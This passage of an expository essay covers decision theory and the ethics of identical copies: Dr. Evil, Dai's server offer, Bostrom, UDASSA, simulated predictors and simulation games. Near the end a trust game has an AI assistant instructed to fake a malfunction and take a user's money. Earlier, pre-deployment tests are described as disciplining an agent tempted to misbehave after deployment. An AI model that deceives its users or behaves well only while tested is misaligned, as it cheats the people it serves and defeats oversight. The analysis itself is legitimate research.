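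The third claim is the controversial one. To support it, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, keeping the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that someone would have woken with exactly these memories either way, so he has learned nothing about the toss.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects this step. Whoever wakes has new sensations and passing thoughts, and he doesn't know that they are irrelevant to whether he is Al. Weatherson distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, as with a fair roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where we don't. He counts the question of whether one is Al or his duplicate as a case of uncertainty. He would treat the two possibilities alike, but Al's credence in each might be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, rather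 than exactly 1/2.

Weatherson also argues that equal credences cause trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. Morgan learns that she is one of an endless series of duplicates and that Dr. Evil wipes her memory every fifty years, forever. Invisible ink on her left leg records her number in the series, and ink on her right leg records how many times she has lost her memory. If she supposes that the left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers are no larger, so the right number is almost certainly larger. If she instead supposes that the right number is 68, the same reasoning makes the left number almost certainly larger. This works for any numbers she picks, so she can reach opposite conclusions about which is larger. Weatherson concedes that the argument is not conclusive, because a defender of equal credences can give up one of the usual rules for infinite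 probabilities.

Weatherson's objection may not justify Dr. Evil in refusing to surrender. If torture is 100 times as bad as failure, Dr. Evil should surrender whenever his credence that he is Dup is above about 0.01, so he should surrender if that credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The question stays open only if the range extends almost to zero, though Weatherson allows that ranges as wide as 0 to 1 can be reasonable.

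*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) formally studies threats of this kind as problems in which a simulator may test an agent several times before deploying it. Such tests can have what the paper calls a "disciplining" effect, giving the agent a reason to behave well most or all of the time even if it would gain by behaving badly after deployment.

Elga is uncomfortable with his own conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have defended himself with more copies. If Dr. Evil had installed hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, all in the same mental state as himself and all facing torture if they surrendered, he would have to conclude when the message arrived that he was probably one of them, and he would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions of brains, in what Elga calls a "brain race".

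Suppose the Force threatens to torture k duplicates and Dr. Evil threatens to torture m brains equally severely. An agent who thinks he is equally likely to be any of them does better by surrendering if k − m is greater than the value of Dr. Evil's plans divided by the badness of torture. If the plans are worth less than avoiding torture, he surrenders exactly when k is larger than m.

These copies affect the outcome only by changing what the real Dr. Evil believes about himself. That belief determines whether he fires, so creating copies can save or destroy the Earth. If Dr. Evil foresaw the message, he would have an ordinary causal reason to install the brains, since they would stop him from surrendering later. Some copies are tortured either way. If the Force has more of them, everyone surrenders and Dr. Evil's brains are tortured, and if Dr. Evil has more, everyone refuses and the Force's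 duplicates are.

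## What another identical run is worth

Dr. Evil's copies mattered because of what they led him to believe about himself. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, used a different offer from Omega to raise the separate question of whether another identical run of a mind is worth anything in itself.

Omega tells you that everyone you know lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running on servers scattered across the real universe. The copies began with the same code and data, never communicate, and will almost certainly stay in step until the universe ends. Omega is appearing in all of them at once. The organisation that runs the servers has almost no money left, and Omega lets you choose what it does next:

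- **A:** It keeps one copy running until the end of the universe and shuts down the other 99.
- **B:** It gambles its remaining money at odds of 99 to 1. It has a 1% chance of winning and keeping all 100 copies running. If it loses, it shuts down every copy.

On average, one copy survives either way, and the organisation's utilitarian guidelines don't favour either option. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too. He calls the intuition behind this "identical copy immortality", meaning that as long as one copy of him lives on, gaining or losing extra copies matters little.

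Let v(n) be the value of n identical runs, with v(1) = 1. Option A is worth v(1) and option B is worth 0.01 × v(100). The table compares three rules. The linear rule gives every run full value, while the square-root rule gives each extra run less value than the one before. Under unification, the view that identical runs contain only one experience between them, a hundred runs are worth no more than one.

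| Rule | Value of 100 runs | A | B | Chance of winning at which B equals A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Square root | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Unification | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |

Preferring A is weak evidence for unification. One commenter pointed out that any particular simulation has a 1% chance of surviving under either option, but only A guarantees that some copy survives. Even someone who is almost sure of the linear rule should therefore take A if they give the other rules any credence, because A is no worse than B under the linear rule. A better test would raise the chance of winning. At 5%, B is five times as good as A under the linear rule, but A is still twice as good as B under the square-root rule.

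Another commenter attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion. People often prefer a sure $100 to a 1% chance of $10,000, and the usual explanation is that the first $100 is worth more to them than the last. A reply pointed out that this explanation works here only if the first simulation is worth more than the hundredth, and Dai was asking whether it is.

### Spare copies elsewhere

One commenter proposed a variant in which Omega adds that somebody richer is running another 50 copies, which are safe whatever you choose. The commenter also included an option C, in which the organisation switches off all its servers and spends the money on having a good time.

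| Rule | A: 51 runs for certain | B: 1% chance of 150, otherwise 50 | C: 50 runs for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| Square root | 7.141 | 7.123 | 7.071 |
| Unification | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the square-root rule, A's lead over B shrinks from 0.9 to about 0.02, and B needs only a 1.4% chance of winning to be as good as A. Under unification, the lead disappears.

The commenter found indifference between A and B more reasonable here, and thought this should make us doubt our preference for A in the original offer, since there may be other copies of our universe that Omega didn't mention. The commenter still preferred both A and B to C, and took this as a sign that the reasoning had not gone too far. But this preference fits only the first two rules, because someone who accepts unification and believes in the 50 safe copies has no reason to prefer keeping any of the servers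 running.

Unification has the same trouble if the gamble depends on a quantum event and the many-worlds interpretation is true. Then B leaves 100 copies running in branches with 1% of the total weight. If a copy in another branch is as good as a copy in another server room, B also guarantees that some copy survives, and A is no longer better. Dai accepts that his intuition, if applied fully to quantum branches, would imply that we shouldn't care much about dying. He says it applies only partly to them and even less to other possible worlds, but that we have no theory of why.

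At least in Dai's simulation, copy immortality is no comfort about ordinary death, because the 100 copies run identically and an illness that kills you in one kills you in all of them.

### Two experiences or one?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences that feel exactly the same. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two, since one person might have two experiences, or two people might share one. He offers four main arguments:

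1. **Pain.** If unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no objection to doing it on those grounds. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.
2. **An infinite universe.** The universe may well be infinite. If so, chance processes almost certainly produce every possible brain state somewhere. Under unification, nothing we do could then add or prevent any experience.
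3. **Evidence.** In such a universe, somebody measures the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin and somebody else, misled by a fault, measures 3.1. We trust the first reading because far more observers would get it if it were correct. Under unification each possible experience occurs exactly once, so we can't compare frequencies.
4. **Distant brains.** Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has occurred before in a faraway galaxy.

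On a mailing list in 2008, a contributor signing as Bruno called the second argument "wishful thinking". It does seem to infer a fact about experience from the ethics we would like to have. Bostrom would answer that the number of experiences isn't a further physical fact, since everyone agrees that there are two lumps of matter in the same state. He thinks the question gets its content partly from its consequences for ethics and evidence. This answers the objection, but it also means that nobody can first establish duplication and then use it to prove that copying pain is wrong.

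Duplication alone does not solve the problem of an infinite universe either. If infinitely many brains are already in your exact state of pain, one more makes no difference to the total. Bruno suggested that ethics survives because some histories are rare relative to others. Our acts could then change how rare a history is, but this requires a way of weighting repeated experiences, and under unification experiences are not repeated.

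The case for unification that Bostrom discusses comes from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same inputs. A surgeon swaps matching parts between them, one small part at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would end up on the other side even though there was no moment at which you moved. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each lump of brain matter has its own experience throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours. His reply is right as far as it goes, because the puzzle is about who you are, and there could be two experiences at every stage.

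One can also accept duplication but value a second run less than the first. The 2010 forum poll *what value extra copies* was about how long readers would dig a trench with a pickaxe to create an extra copy of themselves that they could never interact with. Some thought the copy would be worthless unless it went on to live differently. Others thought each additional copy would be worth less than the one before, and one argued that value should increase linearly with the number of copies because it does with quantum branches. Another complained that the poll had no option for people who would work to prevent the copy.

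A comment on Dai's post defends diminishing returns with an example in which somebody must shut down eight of ten equally happy people, nine identical Bobs and one Alice. Choosing at random would shut Alice down 80% of the time, and most people would rather keep her and one Bob. But this doesn't count against the linear rule, under which all the options are equally good because two people always remain, so even a slight preference for variety would break the tie. Most people's preference is much less obvious if the choice is between keeping Alice and one Bob or keeping all nine Bobs. The nine Bobs score higher by 9 to 2 under the linear rule and by 3 to 2 under the square-root rule, while Alice and one Bob score higher by 2 to 1 under unification.

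### Cutting a computer in half

These rules all assume that we can count runs. The forum post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a further argument for ignoring copies, which is that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. Bostrom examines what happens to this number as one computer gradually becomes two.

The computer is made of copper wires and runs a simulated mind together with its surroundings.

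1. Current flows along each wire.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through each wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the place of the imaginary plane.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart, adjusting the power so that each carries the original current and voltage.

If duplication is true, there is one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. Bostrom places the change at step 3, because imagining a plane changes nothing and the halves already work separately by step 4. Before step 3, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have gone around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond separately to whatever inputs it received. The current in the wires follows the same path before and after, so the number of experiences depends on what the halves would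 have done in circumstances that never arise.

Under duplication and the linear rule, the organisation in Dai's offer could choose A, then restore the whole value of the original 100 servers by slicing the surviving one into 100 thin ones, for the price of some insulation and electricity. The same assumptions also imply that slicing a computer that runs a mind in pain would be a serious wrong, even though nobody inside could notice any difference.

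Suppose an engineer doubles every component of a computer that runs a mind, but joins the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. Bostrom says this adds no experience. Each doubled component is a single logic gate or memory cell, which is far too simple to have an experience, and the machine would perform the same computation if one of the pair were disconnected. If the engineer joins the outputs less often, so that each separate stretch contains more components, at some point a stretch becomes complex enough that it would have produced an experience on its own. That fragment of the mind's experience then occurs twice.

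Suppose two complete machines run the same mind and regularly compare their states, so that each can correct the other's errors. If they compare after every operation, Bostrom's test suggests that there is one stream of experience. If they compare once an hour, it suggests that there are two for nearly all of each hour. If the mind is in pain, someone could then halve the amount of pain by making the machines compare more often, without changing what either computes. This is as hard to believe as the idea that cutting a wire doubles the amount of pain.

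Bostrom also considers a computer with unreliable parts that happens to go through exactly the right steps on one occasion. He thinks the computer really ran the program if its faulty parts could have failed but didn't, and only mimicked it if some parts failed and gave the right outputs by luck.

In the difficult case, each gate has a 99% chance of giving the correct output, and on this run every gate does. We could lower that chance little by little until the gates produced pure noise, and it would be odd if experience vanished at some exact percentage along the way. Bostrom proposes that the amount of experience falls smoothly, so that a machine might contain 0.85 of a mind, and two machines with leaky insulation between them might contain 1.78. On his view, 0.3 of an experience would feel no fainter to the subject. There would be less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when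 one person is in pain than when two people are.

Such runs would almost never happen by luck. A program with only a thousand gate operations, each 99% reliable, has about a one in 23,000 chance of running correctly, and a program for a mind would need vastly more operations. But because the example involves only one computer, it shows that a defender of unification also needs an account of partial experiences. Bostrom mentions the alternative of saying that it is sometimes indeterminate how many times a program has run. He regards fractional amounts as a way of making the idea of a mind precise enough for such cases.

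Suppose two identical people are in severe pain in separate rooms. According to unification, there is one pain. If a faint hum then starts in one room, the two experiences differ, so there are two pains, and the hum has apparently doubled the suffering.

A commenter on Dai's post avoids this jump by counting a second copy only to the extent that it contains different information. The hum would then add very little. But copies who were identical until yesterday differ only by a day's memories, so this rule implies that torturing both is barely worse than torturing one, which seems wrong.

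Dai rules out divergence by making his copies deterministic and giving them the same inputs. If the 100 simulations were about to diverge, even a believer in unification would soon count 100 different lives. A would then keep one of these lives for certain and B would have a 1% chance of keeping all 100, so the believer would be almost indifferent, as the linear rule recommends. Copies in any ordinary environment would receive different inputs and soon diverge, so the practical importance of Dai's intuition depends greatly on whether it is about copies or about lost futures.

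### Weighting runs by the length of their address

According to the wiki entry *UDASSA*, Dai had used a mailing list to propose another way to count runs, but later gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory. The name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains both parts.

The universal distribution gives every pattern of information a weight, or measure. Feed a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, with a program chosen at random. The measure of a pattern is the probability that the machine prints it. Short programs are likelier to come up than long ones, because each extra bit halves the chance of picking that program. If the shortest program that prints a pattern is K bits long, the pattern's measure is therefore roughly

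(1/2)^K

Under the self-selection assumption, you should think of your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with moments of higher measure more likely to be drawn.

Finney suspects that the shortest programs for minds like ours have two parts. One part produces a universe with simple laws, and the other picks out the observer, like an address. Two runs with equally long addresses together count twice as much as either alone. A run whose address is ten bits longer than another's counts 1/1,024 as much.

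The computer split now causes less trouble. Suppose a computer two atoms thick can be split into two layers, each able to run the same simulation. Before the split, one address points to the upper layer and another to the lower. Afterward, the same addresses point to two separate computers, so the total weight is unchanged and nobody gains by splitting computers. But thicker computers count for more. Moving a person from the two-atom computer to one that is one atom thick halves their expected weight, and so does letting a coin toss decide whether to shut the simulation down. The person should therefore be indifferent between the two, though few people would regard them as equally bad.

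UDASSA also gives a finite total weight for all the copies in an infinite universe. Addresses must get longer and longer to reach infinitely many places, and longer addresses carry less weight. Adding a run nearby therefore changes the total, which it wouldn't do under a simple count.

In Dai's offer, A is worth the weight of the run that the organisation keeps, and B is worth 1% of the total weight of all 100 runs, which is the average weight of one run. The two options are equal if every run has an equally long address. A is better only if the surviving run is easier to locate than the average run. This fits Dai's remark that some of his own ideas conflicted with his preference for A.

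This result assumes that the addresses are something like coordinates. A short address might instead describe the organisation's servers and then specify one of them. Choosing among 100 servers takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, extra bits. Each run would then have only about a hundredth of the weight of a sole survivor, whose address wouldn't need those bits. The 100 together would count for no more than one, and A would be far better under UDASSA, as it is under unification. Finney states that exact copies add measure, which fits coordinates better, but under UDASSA the measure depends on which programs are shortest, and no general method can find them.

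The weights also depend on the choice of Turing machine. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians can usually ignore for long patterns. But it matters to someone deciding which of two servers to save, because a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. This arbitrariness is a serious defect if the weights measure how much each experience really exists. It is less serious if they only express how much the agent cares, but then the agent needs a reason to care less about a person whose address is longer.

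### Algorithmic idealism

In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), the physicist Markus Müller starts from similar mathematics but reaches nearly the opposite view of copies. He replaces "What is the world like?" with "What should I expect to experience next?" as the basic question of physics. His approach has two postulates.

1. Everything there is to say about an agent at a given moment depends on its self state, an abstract pattern such as the information in a brain at that moment.
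2. An agent moves at random from one self state to the next, with the likelihoods that a universal method of induction would predict from the present state.

In his simplest model, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds another digit. Solomonoff induction gives the probability that the next digit is a 0 or a 1, favouring short programs that fit the digits so far. If a computable process produces the digits, these predictions almost surely approach the correct probabilities.

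On this view, an agent is its self state rather than any particular copy, and that state is present wherever a brain or computer is in it. Asking whether you are "really" one of the simulated copies is therefore a mistake. Müller rejects the simulation argument's step from "most minds like mine are simulated" to "I am probably simulated". However many simulations are running, you should expect whatever induction predicts from your present state, which is normally that things will continue as they have.

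*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2026), a talk on the same theory, includes an example from work with Caroline Jones. An experimenter duplicates a woman named Freya inside a closed laboratory. A colleague asks which side of the room she is on, and the process destroys whichever copy is slower to answer. The colleague, who doesn't know about the duplication, assumes she had a definite probability of finding herself on the right. Jones and Müller argue that no such probability exists, because there were two Freyas with two different observations. UDASSA has a related gap, since it gives weights to separate moments of experience but has no rule for which later moment continues an earlier one.

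Müller concludes that if a simulation runs without outside interference, its inhabitants will continue to experience the simulated world after someone switches the computer off, because that world is the best explanation for their experiences. He compares such a simulation to a film rather than a zoo. In his simplest model, the shutdown changes their prospects by only a minuscule amount.

This would make A, B and even C in Dai's offer almost equally good for people in an isolated simulation. But the simulation in Dai's offer is no longer isolated, because Omega has just appeared in it and told the people there about the servers. Müller says that the effects of a shutdown depend on how much information comes in from outside, and his theory doesn't yet specify how much a single conversation would matter.

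There is little independent reason to rely on the theory here. Müller designed it to agree with ordinary physics in ordinary situations, so successful laboratory predictions can't favour it over the usual view. Where the two differ, only the person concerned could observe the result. Müller also regards the simplest model as preliminary, partly because its self states can never forget anything. And if a closed simulation is like a film, it is hard to see what would be wrong with running one full of suffering. That kind of result led Bostrom to reject unification.

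### If a copy counts for one-boxing, must it count here?

It is not necessarily inconsistent to give a copy weight when facing Omega's boxes but none when deciding which servers to keep. A copy can enter a decision in three ways: the choice may control what the copy does, the agent may believe that it is the copy, or the agent may care what happens to the copy. An agent who takes one box for either of the first two reasons may still be indifferent to losing copies.

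| | Newcomb's problem with one copy | Dai's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the agent's procedure controls | 2 | 100 |
| Credence in being any particular run | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| Effect of how much another run matters | None, because the copy runs whatever the agent chooses | Decides between A and B |

In Newcomb's problem, let w be the value that the agent places on the copy's life. Omega runs the copy and switches it off whether the copy takes one box or two, so w adds equally to the value of both options and cancels out. An FDT agent gains $999,000 by one-boxing even if w is zero, because it needs the copy only for its output. If Neal is right that an agent might be the copy, a CDT agent also has reason to take one box, as long as it wants the original to have the money, even if it doesn't think the copy's existence is good.

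The value of the copy's life would matter if the choice affected whether the copy survived. Suppose Omega let the copy live on only if the copy took both boxes. The FDT agent's gain from one-boxing would then be $999,000 − w, where w is the value the agent places on the copy's life, so the agent would take both boxes if w were more than $999,000. The agent would still control the same number of runs.

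In Dai's offer, the first two considerations do not affect the choice. All 100 versions of you give the same answer, so it doesn't matter how the organisation combines them, and it carries out that answer only once. Your credence in being any particular run is 1/100, which gives you a 1% chance of being in a surviving simulation under either option. If you care only about that chance, you should be indifferent. Otherwise the choice depends on v(n), and one-boxing does not determine whether v(100) is 1, 10 or 100. In the "sim" game, by contrast, your choice changes how many people exist and what each receives, so credence and value both affect the answer. An agent might also pay to run a copy only for the information it provides, which would not determine v(n) either.

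So the argument fails in its simple form, but it has some force against an agent who combines unification with the claim "I have a 1/2 chance of being the copy". That claim seems to require two points of view the agent could occupy. If there is only one experience, present in both places, it is unclear what the agent is uncertain about. Bostrom's distinction between people and experiences offers one answer, because two people might share one experience and each wonder which of them they are. A believer in unification could also give up the 1/2 credence and one-box as an FDT agent does. Neither response requires them to value the second run.

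A different appeal to consistency compares copies with future selves. You can't interact with the person you will be in ten years or with a copy in another galaxy, yet you protect that future person's life. One respondent to the pickaxe poll gave a good reason to treat them differently: he wanted his present memories and plans to lead to new and pleasant experiences, and a copy living an identical life adds nothing new. This reason is weaker for copies that will diverge, since each has new experiences ahead.

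The comparison with quantum branches is harder for a defender of unification to answer. Someone who accepts many worlds normally cares twice as much about an outcome with twice the probability, although the person in each branch may have the same experience. It seems arbitrary to give such weight to branches and none to an identical run on a second computer. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues that ignoring copies seriously undermines some of the most attractive derivations of quantum probabilities within the many-worlds interpretation. A defender of unification can reply that physics gives each branch a definite weight, while the thick computer shows that the number of runs may have no definite value. But the defender must still explain why a branch's weight should matter to someone who thinks that repeating an experience adds nothing.

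## When the agent can simulate the predictor or another player

A simulation can be worth running for the information it provides, even if another run of a mind has no value in itself. So far Omega has run the simulations, but now suppose the agent has the faster computer and can simulate Omega.

### More computing power, less money

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher described, Omega predicts the agent's choice from a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, without running a copy of the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory, which normally recommends taking one box, and it can simulate Omega completely. Forum writers call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

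1. Before choosing, the agent runs Omega's program and learns what Omega predicted.
2. The prediction is now certain. It stays the same whether the agent imagines taking one box or two, so taking both looks $1,000 better.
3. The agent takes both boxes.
4. Omega knew that the agent would run the program and then reason this way, so it had already predicted two boxes and left the opaque box empty.

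The agent leaves with $1,000. An agent with a slower computer could not have finished step 1, so it would have kept treating the prediction as dependent on its own output and taken one box. Omega would have foreseen this and put $1,000,000 inside. The extra computing power therefore costs the agent $999,000.

Free information normally can't make an agent worse off if nobody else reacts to the agent's having it, because the agent can ignore it. Here, Omega fills the box according to what the agent will do with the information, so having it can leave the agent worse off. Running Omega's program is much like looking into a transparent box, except that this Omega makes no copies, so the agent can't suspect that it is one.

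A CDT agent loses nothing by simulating Omega, because it would have taken both boxes anyway. The simulation is a problem only for theories that recommend taking one box, because their advantage over CDT disappears once the agent has enough computing power to run it.

Vladimir Slepnev, a writer on decision theory, devised a formal model in which Omega and the agent both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false. Omega fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act leads to $1,000,000, and so on down, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof.

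| | Omega | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts Omega | Arithmetic, long search | Set theory, short search | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates Omega | Set theory, short search | Arithmetic, long search | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent has too little time to repeat Omega's search, but its axioms imply that Omega's proofs are sound. It can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if it takes only that box, so it does. In the second case, the agent has time to repeat Omega's whole search and prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. It takes both either way, and Omega's stronger axioms are enough to prove this in advance.

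One can defend the second agent because it can't prove from its axioms that Omega's axioms are consistent. It therefore has no assurance that Omega predicts correctly, which Newcomb's problem normally assumes. It is still troubling that the agent proves one-boxing would yield nothing, when an agent known to one-box would have found a million dollars.

### Deciding before computing

The obvious remedy is for the agent to choose a policy before it simulates Omega. If its policy is to take one box whatever the simulation shows, Omega can work this out without running a copy of the agent and will fill the box. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents choosing whole policies instead of single acts as a promising direction for decision theory.

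Their blackmail example illustrates the benefit. A researcher who can predict an AI system perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the stock market, costing the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. The AI can stop the virus by sending the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI is going to pay. An AI that follows CDT would pay once the virus is out, since $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases it. If the AI's policy is never to pay, the researcher doesn't release the virus.

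That policy is risky if some blackmailers attack without predicting anything. Suppose an AI that refuses to pay still faces the attack with probability g, while an AI that pays always faces it. Refusing then costs $150 million × g on average and paying costs $100 million, so refusing is better only if g is below 2/3.

To apply the remedy to "agent simulates predictor", the agent has to decide how much to compute before choosing its policy. It has to think long enough to understand the boxes, the payoffs and roughly how Omega works, but it must choose its policy before it works out the prediction. No fixed number of steps works for every problem, because a short limit produces bad policies in complicated situations and a long one lets a fast agent finish simulating a simple Omega. The agent may also need some of what it computes afterwards to carry out its policy, so it needs a rule for which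 of those results to use.

Demski and Garrabrant list a general form of this problem, which they call logical updatelessness, among the open problems of decision theory. In Nesov's mugging, the planner imagines the moment before a coin toss and gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, but here it has to imagine the moment before a calculation. Omega's program has only one possible output, and standard probability theory gives a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows, so an agent that is still uncertain about the output needs a different account of probability. Nobody has worked out how to combine one with updateless decision theory.

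Deciding early can also turn into a contest. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A human plays against an updateless agent. She doesn't really know how it works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee this and write 1. It does, so she gets $9 and the agent gets only $1, even though it is the better predictor.

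The updateless agent could decide beforehand to write 5 whatever it foresees. A human who understood this would also write 5, and both would get $5, but a human who didn't would still write 9, and both would get nothing. If the agent thinks the human will understand with probability h, writing 5 has an expected value of $5 × h, compared with $1 for giving in, so it should write 5 if h is above 20%. If both players commit to 9, neither gets anything. Choosing a policy early therefore works well against an Omega whose own behaviour is fixed, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do against another player who is also trying to commit first.

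### When each side simulates the other

If the agent and the other player each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither ever gets an answer, however fast its computer is. The agent's simulation of the other player begins by simulating the agent, which begins by simulating the other player, and so on forever.

Researchers have studied this regress using games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and then acts for its owner. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs than before. The table shows one player's points.

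| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

From the 1980s onwards, several economists and computer scientists proposed a solution that avoids simulation. A player submits a program that compares its own text with the other program's and cooperates only if the two are identical. If both players submit this program, both get 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. But the players have to agree on the exact text, because two versions that differ by a single comma will defect against each other.

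*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes ε-grounded FairBot, a more forgiving program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two FairBots meet, each simulation can start another, but each run has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating, which ends the chain. Every program above the last one then copies its cooperation. With ε at 1%, the chain is on average 100 runs long.

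A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 points if FairBot happens to cooperate and 1 point otherwise, or

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

With ε at 1%, a program that always defects averages 1.04 points against FairBot, far below the 3 points for cooperating. A program that defects only sometimes can do better, because it may cooperate when FairBot simulates it. But no program averages more than 3 points against FairBot if ε is at most 1/3.

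### Paying to see the other player's move

If only one player can simulate the other, no regress arises, and the question is whether the benefit of simulating outweighs what that player gives up to do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this question with a game about trust.

Alice has $100,000 in the bank and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects this and keeps her money in the bank, so neither side gains anything.

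Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and find out exactly what it will do. The AI can't tell whether it is in the simulation. If Alice runs the simulation, she will trust the AI only when the simulated AI cooperates. The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
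| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice can't simply simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always have the AI cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would have it defect. The game does have a Nash equilibrium in which both sides randomise. At that equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

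Let d be the probability that the AI defects. In thousands of dollars, blind trust is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d to Alice and simulating is worth 25(1 − d) − 7. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 7%. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates rather than trusting blindly. Bobble gets 25 from cooperation and (1 − s) × 150 from defection, which are equal when s is 5/6. At these probabilities, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

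The price of simulating the AI also equals the average amount Alice would gain from knowing its move. When the AI defects 7% of the time, Alice's best choice without knowing its move is to trust it, which earns her $16,250 on average. If she learned the move for free, she would gain $25,000 in 93% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $23,250, which is $7,000 more. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this equality holds in every equilibrium in which a player simulates only some of the time. The player would always simulate if the information were worth more than its price, and never if it were worth less.

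The price therefore affects Bobble's behaviour and not Alice's, as repeating the calculation with other prices shows.

| Price of a simulation | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 |
| Above $20,000 | Usually | Never | $0 |

Alice has to simulate just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. That frequency doesn't depend on the price of a simulation, so she doesn't simulate more often as simulation gets cheaper. Above $20,000 no simulation is worth buying, because the information is worth at most that much to her, whatever Bobble does.

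Simulation makes cooperation possible, but the old outcome also remains possible. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, a simulation would reveal a cooperative AI too rarely to be worth running, so she walks away. Bobble then has nothing to gain by making the AI more honest.

Alice's position is like Omega's. Kovařík and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker resemble trust games in which one side can predict the other, except that the predictor in those problems follows a fixed rule. Alice has her own interests and skips the prediction when it isn't worth the money, so Bobble can profit by occasionally cheating her.

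### When simulation backfires

Simulation helps both players when only a lack of trust prevents them from cooperating. Suppose both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could publicly commit to one act before the other player responded. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, it creates an equilibrium in which both are better off, except in some games with exact ties between payoffs.

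If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins $1 if the numbers match and loses $1 if they don't. The simulator loses 80 cents on average if it can't simulate the other player, but wins $1 every time if it can do so for free.

The ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it, even if using it is free and optional. In the next game, the simulator's payoff is listed first.

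| | Simulated player picks left | Simulated player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated player picks left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator responds with down and gets 2. If the simulator instead simulates the other player before choosing, it will respond to left with down, which gives the simulated player 1, and to right with up, which gives the simulated player 2. The simulated player therefore picks right, and the simulator gets only 1. The simulator would like to promise not to simulate, but the simulated player has no reason to believe the promise.

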